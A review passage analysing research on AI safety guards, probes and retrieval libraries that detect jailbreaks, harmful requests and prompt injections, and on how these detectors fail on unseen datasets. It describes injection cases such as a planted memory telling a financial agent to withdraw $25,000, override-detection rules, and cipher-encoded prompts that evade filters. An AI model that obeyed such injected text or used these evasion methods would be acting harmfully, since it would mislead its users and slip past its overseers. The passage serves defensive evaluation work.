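To adapt Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues set aside 30% of each outside dataset and used the rest for testing. They clustered the set-aside prompts and added 1,691 representative examples to the library without retraining the classifier. They also tried smaller additions, made by clustering the 1,691 examples again. The scores are averages over the original and distorted prompts.

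| Local examples added | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

One table in the paper lists the last I2P++ average as 0.912, which is an error. The nine scores above it average about 0.68, and both the text and another table give 0.677.

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total gain on I2P++ and 75% of the gain on UD. But going from 850 to 1,691 examples still raised the I2P++ score by 0.100, more than the two previous doublings combined, so the gains from adding local examples had not levelled off.

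This is adaptation using a small number of added examples rather than transfer, because those examples come from the same datasets as the test prompts. It also required more labelled data than was added, since clustering selected the 1,691 examples from 9,264 labelled ones among the prompts set aside. A developer who could label only 212 prompts would have to choose them some other way and might not get the same benefit.

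The I2P++ gain may also be weak evidence that the classifier recognises harm. All the safe prompts in that dataset are photo captions, while the unsafe ones are requests to an image generator. Once the library contains both, the classifier can do well by distinguishing captions from requests. The captions come from COCO, which has about five for each photo. Unless Chen and colleagues kept each photo's captions together when they split the data, some safe library entries describe the same photos as safe test prompts.

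A test of transfer would add examples from one outside dataset and measure the effect on the other, but Chen and colleagues put examples from both into a single library. Only 426 UD prompts were set aside, so at least 1,265 of the 1,691 examples, about three quarters, came from I2P++.

### ALRPHFS on other agent tasks

Xiang and colleagues drew the patterns in ALRPHFS from R-Judge's agent interactions, which cover 27 scenarios and ten types of risk, and tested the refined library on other agent benchmarks.

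One example in the paper shows how a general pattern can apply to an unfamiliar task. An agent working as a financial analyst retrieved a planted memory telling it to withdraw $25,000 from a client's account, supposedly to test an emergency procedure. The closest patterns in the library describe an agent blindly using a tool on unauthenticated instructions, and unauthorised actions triggered by an unverifiable source. Neither banks nor money are mentioned in them. Their similarity scores were about 0.61, too low for immediate blocking, so a model reviewed the case and judged it harmful.

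The main comparison is again with AGrail, which writes safety checks for each task. Besides TrustAgent, the tests include Mind2Web-SC for web tasks and EICU-AC for access to hospital records. All three systems in the table used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Defence | TrustAgent ASR | TrustAgent FPR | Web accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.00% | 26.09% | 52.00% | 56.67% | 55.40% |
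| AGrail | 45.68% | 45.84% | 98.40% | 97.80% | 72.66% |
| ALRPHFS | 28.57% | 19.24% | 97.00% | 80.00% | 80.55% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the hospital result to the generality of the risks their patterns describe. This generality helps across different tasks but makes the patterns somewhat less accurate where the rules are rigid. For example, a hospital might let nurses read medication records but not billing records. A pattern about unauthorised access fits any request that breaks this rule, but it doesn't contain the rule, so the model has to work out from the context whether a particular nurse may open a particular record, while a check that spells out the permissions can decide this directly.

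*AGrail* (2025) reports strong transfer between domains, but in this comparison the system did well only on the two tests with clearer rules. On TrustAgent, where the right rule is harder to write in advance, it missed nearly half of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.

The explanation doesn't fit all the results. Xiang and colleagues also apply it to the web tasks, but ALRPHFS scored about the same as AGrail there when both used GPT-4o-mini. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ALRPHFS's accuracy fell to 76.00% on the web tasks, compared with 94.00% for AGrail, but rose to 88.89% on the hospital tasks. The choice of model evidently mattered as much as the kind of rule. The hospital test may also be very small, since the scores for the models alone are all consistent with a total of 30 cases. If so, the gap between 80.00% and 97.80% is only about five cases.

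Which method has the higher overall average also depends on how much each test counts. Xiang and colleagues weight the average by the number of cases. AGrail was about 54% accurate on TrustAgent and about 98% on the other two tests, so its average of 72.66% implies that TrustAgent supplied about 58% of the cases. If the three tests counted equally, AGrail would average 83.5% and ALRPHFS between 82.8% and 85.9%, roughly a tie. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, AGrail would average 84% or 85%, ahead of ALRPHFS at 81%.

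It is also unclear how much the stored patterns contributed. The model alone scored 56.67% on the hospital test, well below ALRPHFS, but ALRPHFS also gives the model a more elaborate procedure for reviewing cases. Xiang and colleagues did not test the same procedure with an empty library, which would have separated the two effects.

### When a general rule needs local exceptions

In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores written rules based on users' reports of mistakes. They point out that a broad rule lets a few reports influence many later decisions, but can cover cases that need different answers. Sharing information with a colleague, for example, is fine for routine coordination but may be wrong if it involves a client's insurance details.

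If one decision covers every case under a broad rule, narrower rules can correct at most this share of all decisions:

correctable errors = share of cases under the rule × min(r, 1 − r)

Here r is the fraction of a rule's cases that the system should refuse. Suppose a rule covers 20% of all cases and allows them, but the system should refuse 30% of them. Narrower rules could then correct up to 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of all decisions. If every case under the rule needs the same answer, the formula gives zero.

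Kim and colleagues therefore add local rules only where users' reports conflict. In their tests on privacy decisions and harmful agent tasks, the rules produced the largest improvements. This supports Xiang and colleagues' account of the hospital result, although Kim and colleagues did not move a finished set of rules from one threat to another.

A broad rule that has been right only once or twice can also look more reliable than it is. LiSA records how often each rule has been right (s) and wrong (c), and represents its likely accuracy by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c. It then scores the rule by a low percentile of that distribution instead of by its observed accuracy. With the 10th percentile, a rule that has been right once and never wrong would score 0.32, while one that has been right nine times and never wrong would score 0.79. The system uses a broad rule only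 once its score passes a threshold.

Some stored knowledge is tied to particular tools. ToolShield, an existing defence for agents, builds its safety experience by exploring each new tool, according to *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own defence learns an internal signal that steers the agent away from harmful actions, and has no library. After training in one tool domain, it kept the attack success rate below 7% in eight others. All the attacks split a harmful task across several innocent-looking requests, so the results do not show transfer to a new kind of threat, only to new tools.

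### Classifiers trained on chemical or cyber harm

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained classifiers on threats that the library studies don't cover. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models from 2025 on about 50,000 synthetic conversations about either chemical or cyber harm. Each prompt contained a policy and a conversation, and the model had to answer 1 if the conversation matched the policy and 0 if it didn't.

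A model trained on cyber harm also flagged conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, even when its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing" and treat it as a failure, because the model had learned a broader rule than the one in its prompt.

The evidence doesn't show that the extra flags would be accurate enough to help a developer who wants to block every kind of harm. The model became more confident that chemical harm matches the cyber policy, but a model that flagged everything to do with dangerous chemicals would show the same increase. The experiment doesn't show how well the model separates harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry, and the paper gives no score for the cyber-trained model when the prompt asks about chemical harm.

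A second failure also suggests that the model was not following its instructions. After training on harm, the model was shown similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before the training. Martin and Roger call this "sticking". Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both problems, with only a slight loss on the original task.

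Martin and Roger are right to treat overflowing as a failure of scope. A service may allow some requests that a general harm filter would block, or send cyber and chemical cases to different reviewers. Neither arrangement works if the operator can't rely on the policy in the prompt. Some transfer was useful, though, because training on cyber harm made the models better at spotting AI agents that take dangerous actions nobody requested.

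Differences between the two policies are another obstacle to moving a library. The cyber policy depends heavily on purpose. It allows education, defence and authorised testing, and blocks attempts to attack or deceive. The chemical policy covers any conversation about making, acquiring or using the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents, with no exception for education. A request to explain how something works could therefore be labelled safe in a cyber library and unsafe in a chemical one. If a library were moved from one domain to the other, a search could find the right kind of example but return the wrong label.

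The conversations were also easier than real traffic because the model that generated them was instructed to stick to clear cases. Good scores on this data are therefore weak evidence of performance on requests near the policy boundary.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors that read a model's internal activity, using separate training and test data for biological and chemical misuse. This design can't show whether a detector trained on biological misuse would work on chemical requests. Vocabulary shared by experts and attackers was a problem in both domains. Requiring suspicious signals in several parts of a conversation, instead of one or two alarming words, improved detection in both.

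The same training method worked for biological and chemical misuse, but the best source of internal signals differed. For biological misuse, He and colleagues used the activity of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. For chemical misuse, they used the layers that process each position in the text separately.

Researchers tested whether detectors transfer to encoded text by fine-tuning models to communicate in ciphers, then applying detectors built for the original models without changing them. The detectors still reached an AUC above 0.98. This is encouraging for detectors that read a model's internal activity, but only the form of the harmful content changed, not its subject. A library that uses a separate embedding model has no access to those internal signals, and encoded prompts defeated the embedding-based Reflex-Guard filter until a program decoded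 them.

### Whether different threats need different detectors

If different threats require different judgements, a detector trained on one kind of threat should detect it better than a general detector of the same size. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* with GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, sorted into 15 categories of harm. They grouped the categories into five domains and trained a specialist for each. The table compares these specialists with one general model, all of them Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 billion parameters. The F1 scores measure how well each model names the specific category of harm.

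| Domain | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 |

The specialist models did better in four of the five domains, but their task was easier because each chose among only the few categories in its own domain, while the general model chose among all 15. The large lead in agent safety may be partly due to format, since records of agents using tools look very different from ordinary chats.

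The advantage almost disappeared when the systems only had to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. Mo and colleagues combined the specialists with a 4-billion-parameter router, a model that decides which specialists should examine a conversation. This system was right 89.21% of the time, compared with 89.17% for a single 4-billion-parameter guard. The results therefore support separate detectors mainly for services that need to know which rule a request breaks, not just whether to block it.

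One of the simpler routers worked much like a pattern library, choosing specialists by the stored examples nearest to the new conversation. It was the weakest router tested, with 71.33% accuracy on safe and unsafe conversations. The nearest examples may have matched the conversation only in topic, as with Class-RAG on social media posts.

Mo and colleagues also added the five domains one at a time. Fine-tuning a single guard on each new domain made it worse at naming categories overall. The specialist system avoided most of this decline by leaving its existing specialists unchanged, but its router still needed examples from every domain. A developer can similarly add separate library entries for each threat, although Mo and colleagues did not test a library this way.

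*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains and also found uneven performance, with each model doing well in some domains and poorly in others. The F1 scores for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, for instance, ranged from 28.3 to 80.2. The models' rankings were more consistent between related topics within one domain, which suggests that a detector is more likely to work on a related topic than on a distant one.

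Detectors can also fail when the method of attack changes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) trained detectors on four families of multi-turn attack and tested them on a fifth. Each family had 200 harmful conversations and 200 harmless ones with a similar structure. On two of the families, the AUC often stayed below 0.5, meaning that detectors trained on the other four often did worse than chance.

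*UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard on several formats, including single prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. The guard improved on formats missing from its training, but the paper makes no claim about entirely new kinds of harm. A guard that can process both chats and agents' actions still needs criteria for what counts as harmful in each.

### A shared mechanism for producing harm

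Different threats may have more in common inside a language model than their wording suggests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that help a model answer harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight W a score:

score = W × (∂L/∂W)

The loss L falls as the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes with W. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by approximately the negative of that weight's score. A weight of 0.2 with a slope of −3 has a score of 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.6 and makes the harmful answer less likely.

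Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under strong jailbreaks, while most other abilities changed little.

The researchers then chose the weights using one kind of harm and tested the model on another, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. To keep the tests separate, they excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Weights chosen using malware requests also reduced harmful answers about the other subjects, and most other pairs gave similar results. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not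 at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

This is good evidence that models produce several kinds of harmful answer through partly shared weights. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that one detector could therefore recognise them all. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights involved in refusing harmful requests, explaining why they are harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether a request is harmful. These sets were largely separate from one another and from the weights for producing harmful answers. A model that had lost most of its ability to produce harm could still recognise it.

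Detection could still have its own mechanism shared across kinds of harm, but Orgad and colleagues didn't test whether the weights for recognising malware also help a model recognise other harms. Their five kinds of harm also didn't include a separate category for biological or chemical weapons.

Most pattern libraries use a separate embedding model for search instead of the weights of the model they protect, which is a further obstacle to transfer. Two requests can activate the same harmful mechanisms in the protected model and still have embeddings that are far apart. Even if the protected model classified a cyber request and a chemical request as harmful, a cyber library would contain no close match for the chemical request unless its entries described something the two requests had in common.

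## Why detectors lose accuracy on unseen datasets

A detector can do badly on a new dataset even when it was built for that type of threat. Most published scores don't reflect this because researchers usually train and test on prompts from the same collections. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, they split the pooled data into five parts and test on each part in turn, using a detector trained on the other four. The detector hasn't seen the test prompts, but it has trained on others from the same source, with the same formatting, phrasing and labelling habits.

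### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains a detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign prompts are mostly ordinary emails and instructions. Fomin merged two very similar password datasets, leaving 17 rounds of testing.

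The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means it gave the harmless prompt a higher score than the harmful one in 0.4% of harmful–harmless pairs in cross-validation, and in 8.8% of pairs on unseen datasets.

AUC was lower on unseen datasets than in cross-validation by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, 8.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B. (The printed AUCs for Qwen 3.5 2B, 0.998 and 0.829, imply a gap of 16.9.) All four probes scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores could not be used to predict that the two Qwen probes would do much worse than the others on unseen datasets.

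The probe performed poorly at the low false positive rates that services need, despite its AUC of 0.912. When Fomin set the threshold to flag only 0.4% of benign prompts, the Llama probe caught 46% of plain harmful requests and about 20% of jailbreaks and indirect injections.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy on prompts from an unseen dataset.

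| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and instruction overrides) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, and the Deepset test has only 116 prompts, so small differences between the columns mean little. Large differences have more than one cause. Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it are the only sources of password-extraction attacks, so leaving them out removes a type of attack as well as a style of prompt.

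Results on unseen datasets also varied with the model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results of an agent's tools, while the Qwen 3.5 2B probe caught none. A detector that works with one model may therefore not work with another.

### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a detector because it reveals which dataset a prompt came from. Shortcuts are easy to learn from these datasets because six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In Mosscap, for instance, every prompt is an attack and comes with the same system prompt about guarding a password. A detector could classify them all correctly by recognising the system prompt.

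Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play. Fomin then measured how much the harmful-prompt detector's weight on each feature depended on any single dataset:

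retention of feature j = the smallest value of (wⱼ without dataset i) / wⱼ, over all datasets i

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight when the detector trains on all the datasets. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 without dataset A, 1.9 without B and 0.2 without C. The ratios are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.10, so the retention is 0.10. The feature is useful almost entirely because of dataset C. If its weight without C had been 1.7, the retention would have been 0.85.

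Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These figures depend on the chosen cutoff, and the one for Llama ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Someone who checked only how well these shortcuts separated the two labels would think they were good attack signals.

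But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. A feature that detects attempts to extract a password would also lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because hardly any other prompts in the data attempt this. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, average AUC on the mixed datasets fell by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

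### Holding out a whole category

A stricter test leaves every dataset in a category out of training. For example, the detector must recognise jailbreaks without having trained on any jailbreak dataset.

| Category | One dataset unseen | Whole category unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

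The large fall for harmful requests makes sense, because AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of blunt requests and training on one helps with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on the rest of the category hardly helped. On LLMail, a set of injections hidden in emails, accuracy even rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other indirect injections from training. Training on examples with the right category label evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise a new dataset in that category.

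### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier depend less on its training datasets. The table shows how each changed accuracy on unseen datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for learning features that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
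| Give them more weight, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

These changes are measured in accuracy and the main gap is measured in AUC, so they can't be subtracted from it, but they are all small. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively.

Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average). The second remedy, removing the directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. If those directions had carried only information about the source, removing them should not have lowered accuracy. They seem to carry some information about harm too, which would explain why it is hard to remove the shortcuts without losing some of that information.

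### Prompts with the harm removed

Fomin's tests don't show what the detectors respond to instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated this by changing the meaning of harmful prompts while keeping their form. They also used probes, each trained on up to 500 prompts from one harmful dataset and up to 500 from one benign dataset.

The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets but much less accurate on other datasets. The accuracy of one Llama 3.1 8B probe fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. These drops are much larger than those Fomin reported, probably in part because each probe was trained on harmful prompts from only one source.

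A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, usually with more than 95% accuracy. A detector can therefore score well on those datasets without understanding what the user is asking for.

To make the "cleaned" prompts, the researchers told GPT-4o to replace each dangerous term with a similar-looking harmless one and to keep the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The right answer for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", but the probes gave that answer for only 8% to 37% of them. Compared with the original test sets, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. (One table caption in the paper describes this as high accuracy on malicious content, which is the wrong way round.)

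GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows the share that the probes correctly called harmless.

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and reworded | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% | 82.7% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

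The cleaned prompts and their reworded versions are about equally harmless, so the probes were mostly reacting to phrasing. But their recovery on the reworded prompts doesn't show that they can recognize harmless content. Wang and colleagues did not reword the original harmful prompts, and a probe that calls any unfamiliar phrasing harmless would produce the same results. The probes' poor accuracy on unseen harmful datasets suggests that they do roughly this.

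The probes were also sensitive to particular words. They falsely flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts from XSTest, which use alarming words innocently.

The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so it did little to make the probes learn anything better. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested the effect of adding such examples. An ordinary probe flagged a median of 80% of harmless "twins" of the attacks. Training with matched harmless examples cut this to 17%, and the new probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Both probes had an AUC near 1.00 on ordinary tests, so those tests did not show which probe was better. The improvement was for applications that also appeared in training, so it supports using a better training set but does not show that this solves the problem of unseen datasets.

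### Hand-written rules under four test conditions

A person writes a text rule with a particular trick in mind, so rules might be expected to travel better than learned features. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested this with a scoring system that adds points for signs that a prompt is trying to overturn its instructions:

- an attempt to cancel earlier instructions, 3.6 points
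- text that imitates a system or developer message, 3.1
- encoding or other evasion, 2.8
- risky instructions to use a tool, 1.8
- giving the model a new role, 1.2
- words from a harmful subject, such as malware, 0.9
- step-by-step phrasing, 0.4

Some combinations add points, and signs of a harmless discussion, such as an explanation of prompt injection, can subtract them. A prompt that cancels earlier instructions (3.6) and asks for encoded output (2.8) gets another 2.0 for the combination, for a total of 8.4. A prompt that asked for help exploiting a software flaw and hiding the evidence scored only 0.9, because it did not try to override any instructions.

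Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. They tested the detectors on held-out prompts from those sources and on three unseen test sets: HarmBench combined with ordinary instructions, a set of injections combined with NotInject (harmless prompts full of words common in attacks), and Qualifire. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts.

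| Detector | Familiar datasets | HarmBench and instructions | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Word frequencies and phrase flags | 0.642 | 0.563 | 0.621 | 0.589 |
| Word frequencies, phrase flags and rules | 0.689 | 0.588 | 0.654 | 0.607 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| RoBERTa (a fine-tuned language model) | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
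| RoBERTa and rules | 0.954 | 0.749 | 0.606 | 0.637 |

No detector ranked first on every dataset, and rankings on familiar datasets poorly predicted rankings on unseen ones. RoBERTa beat the word-frequency detector by 0.36 on familiar datasets but lost to it by 0.17 on the NotInject test.

The phrase flags, which mark wording such as references to the system prompt, hurt performance the most. They helped on the familiar datasets and on HarmBench but hurt on both injection tests. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the NotInject prompts, the word-frequency detector caught 54% of attacks without the flags and 5% with them. A flag for a suspicious phrase also marks harmless prompts that contain it, which is the problem NotInject was designed to expose.

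The scoring rules held up better. Adding them to the flags improved the score in all four tests, by 0.02 to 0.05, although the results varied by more than that between training samples. The researchers always added the rules to the flags, so they didn't test word frequencies and rules without the flags.

The rules helped RoBERTa more at strict thresholds than the table shows. At a false positive rate of 1%, adding them raised the share of attacks caught from 44% to 46% on HarmBench, from 11% to 28% on the NotInject test and from 10% to 12% on Qualifire. Only the NotInject gain is large, and it is uncertain because that test has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only about three false alarms.

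Akinrele and Gowda conclude that the rules work best when a prompt openly tries to cancel instructions, imitate a system message or assign a new role, and worst when the harm lies in the meaning of the request. This is plausible given how the points work, but they did not remove the rules one at a time, so their results can't be used to rank the rules.

Part of the accuracy loss on unseen datasets comes from the threshold. On Qualifire, RoBERTa had a higher AUC than the word-frequency detector (0.840 against 0.743) but a lower macro-F1. It ranked the prompts better, but its threshold had been chosen on familiar data and was wrong for the new scores. Fomin found the same problem, with the best threshold ranging from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

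### Which libraries share the weakness

These studies tested trained classifiers and rules, not detectors that search a library of entries, so they don't measure how far a library's accuracy would fall on an unseen dataset. Two methods that compare a prompt with stored points work more like a library.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* describes a detector that stores between four and twelve points for each label. On three of the four datasets used, its accuracy was 80% to 95% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its accuracy averaged 71.9%, compared with 70.3% for a trained classifier using the same embeddings. Two of the twelve pairs of training and test datasets shared prompts. Without those pairs, the averages are 68.0% for the detector and 66.1% for the classifier.

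Comparing prompts with stored points therefore did not prevent the drop in accuracy. But the training had also adapted the embedding model to the first dataset. A library with a general-purpose embedding model might lose less accuracy on new datasets, though it would probably be less accurate on the first one.

Fomin tested a simpler version with a single centre for each label. On unseen datasets it was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It raised fewer false alarms than the probe on all five benign datasets, but it caught only 34% of the LLMail attacks, while the probe caught 71%. This result is weak evidence about libraries, because a library with thousands of entries can represent far more variety than two centres can.

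Text embeddings also reflect the source of a prompt. In Fomin's data, the average similarity was 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. The library entries closest to a new prompt will therefore tend to come from the dataset it most resembles in form. If every email in a library is an injection attempt, a harmless email may retrieve only attacks.

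Libraries that decide by a similarity threshold or a vote are the most likely to lose accuracy on unseen datasets, particularly if their harmful and harmless entries come from separate datasets. A library built from JailbreakDB could have this problem even if the developer sampled evenly from every source. Class-RAG retrieves equal numbers of harmful and harmless entries so that the classifier can compare a prompt with both, but it still did poorly on outside data until it received examples from that data.

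Detectors that use written descriptions of attack methods should lose less accuracy on unseen datasets, because the descriptions leave out the prompts' formatting. The evidence is incomplete, since EDDF's test used rewritten versions of attacks already in its library.

A language model that makes the final decision can overrule a pattern match that was based on a prompt's format. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models identified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and flagged almost none of the ordinary instructions. However, those harmful prompts were blunt, and the researchers report no such test on the cleaned prompts.

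Subtler attacks are harder for a judging model to catch. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B caught 11% of the indirect injections in one of Fomin's tests and wrongly flagged 1.4% of benign prompts. With three fixed examples, it caught 46% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. Telling it to act as a security analyst had a larger effect than the examples: it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. When a library relies on a judging model, tests should therefore give the judge the same instructions with and without the library.

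### What a fair library test would hold out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes little work for a library, because the tester can delete one source's entries and run the search again. But if the embedding model or the judging model was trained on that source, that model has to be retrained without it. The tester should also delete copies of the source in other collections, such as the WildJailbreak prompts in JailbreakDB.

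Near-copies shared between training and test data matter more for a library than for a classifier, because one close match can decide the verdict. In *Gate AI*, a company's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group prompts that share about 80% of their five-character sequences and keep each group on one side of the split. They use this only to check their headline scores, which come from ordinary random splits, and they acknowledge that it misses heavy paraphrases. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also keeps each rewritten prompt on the same side as its original.

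Embeddings can find some of the copies that character counts miss. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) records the similarity between each test prompt and its nearest neighbour in the training data. A pattern library's search already computes this similarity, so testers could report accuracy separately for prompts with and without a close match.

The underlying requests need to differ as well. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one released attack set all make the same request and differ mainly in the text added at the end. A library might catch the whole set with one stored entry. To fix this, the paper introduces a new version with 850 different requests.

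The harmless test prompts should also come from an unseen source, and some should have the same format as the attacks. Otherwise, the library can pass the test by matching formats. The tester should fix the similarity threshold and the number of retrieved entries before looking at the unseen dataset, given how far the best threshold moved in Fomin's study.

To test the library on a new kind of attack, the tester also has to remove every entry for one attack method or threat domain, whichever dataset the entries came from.
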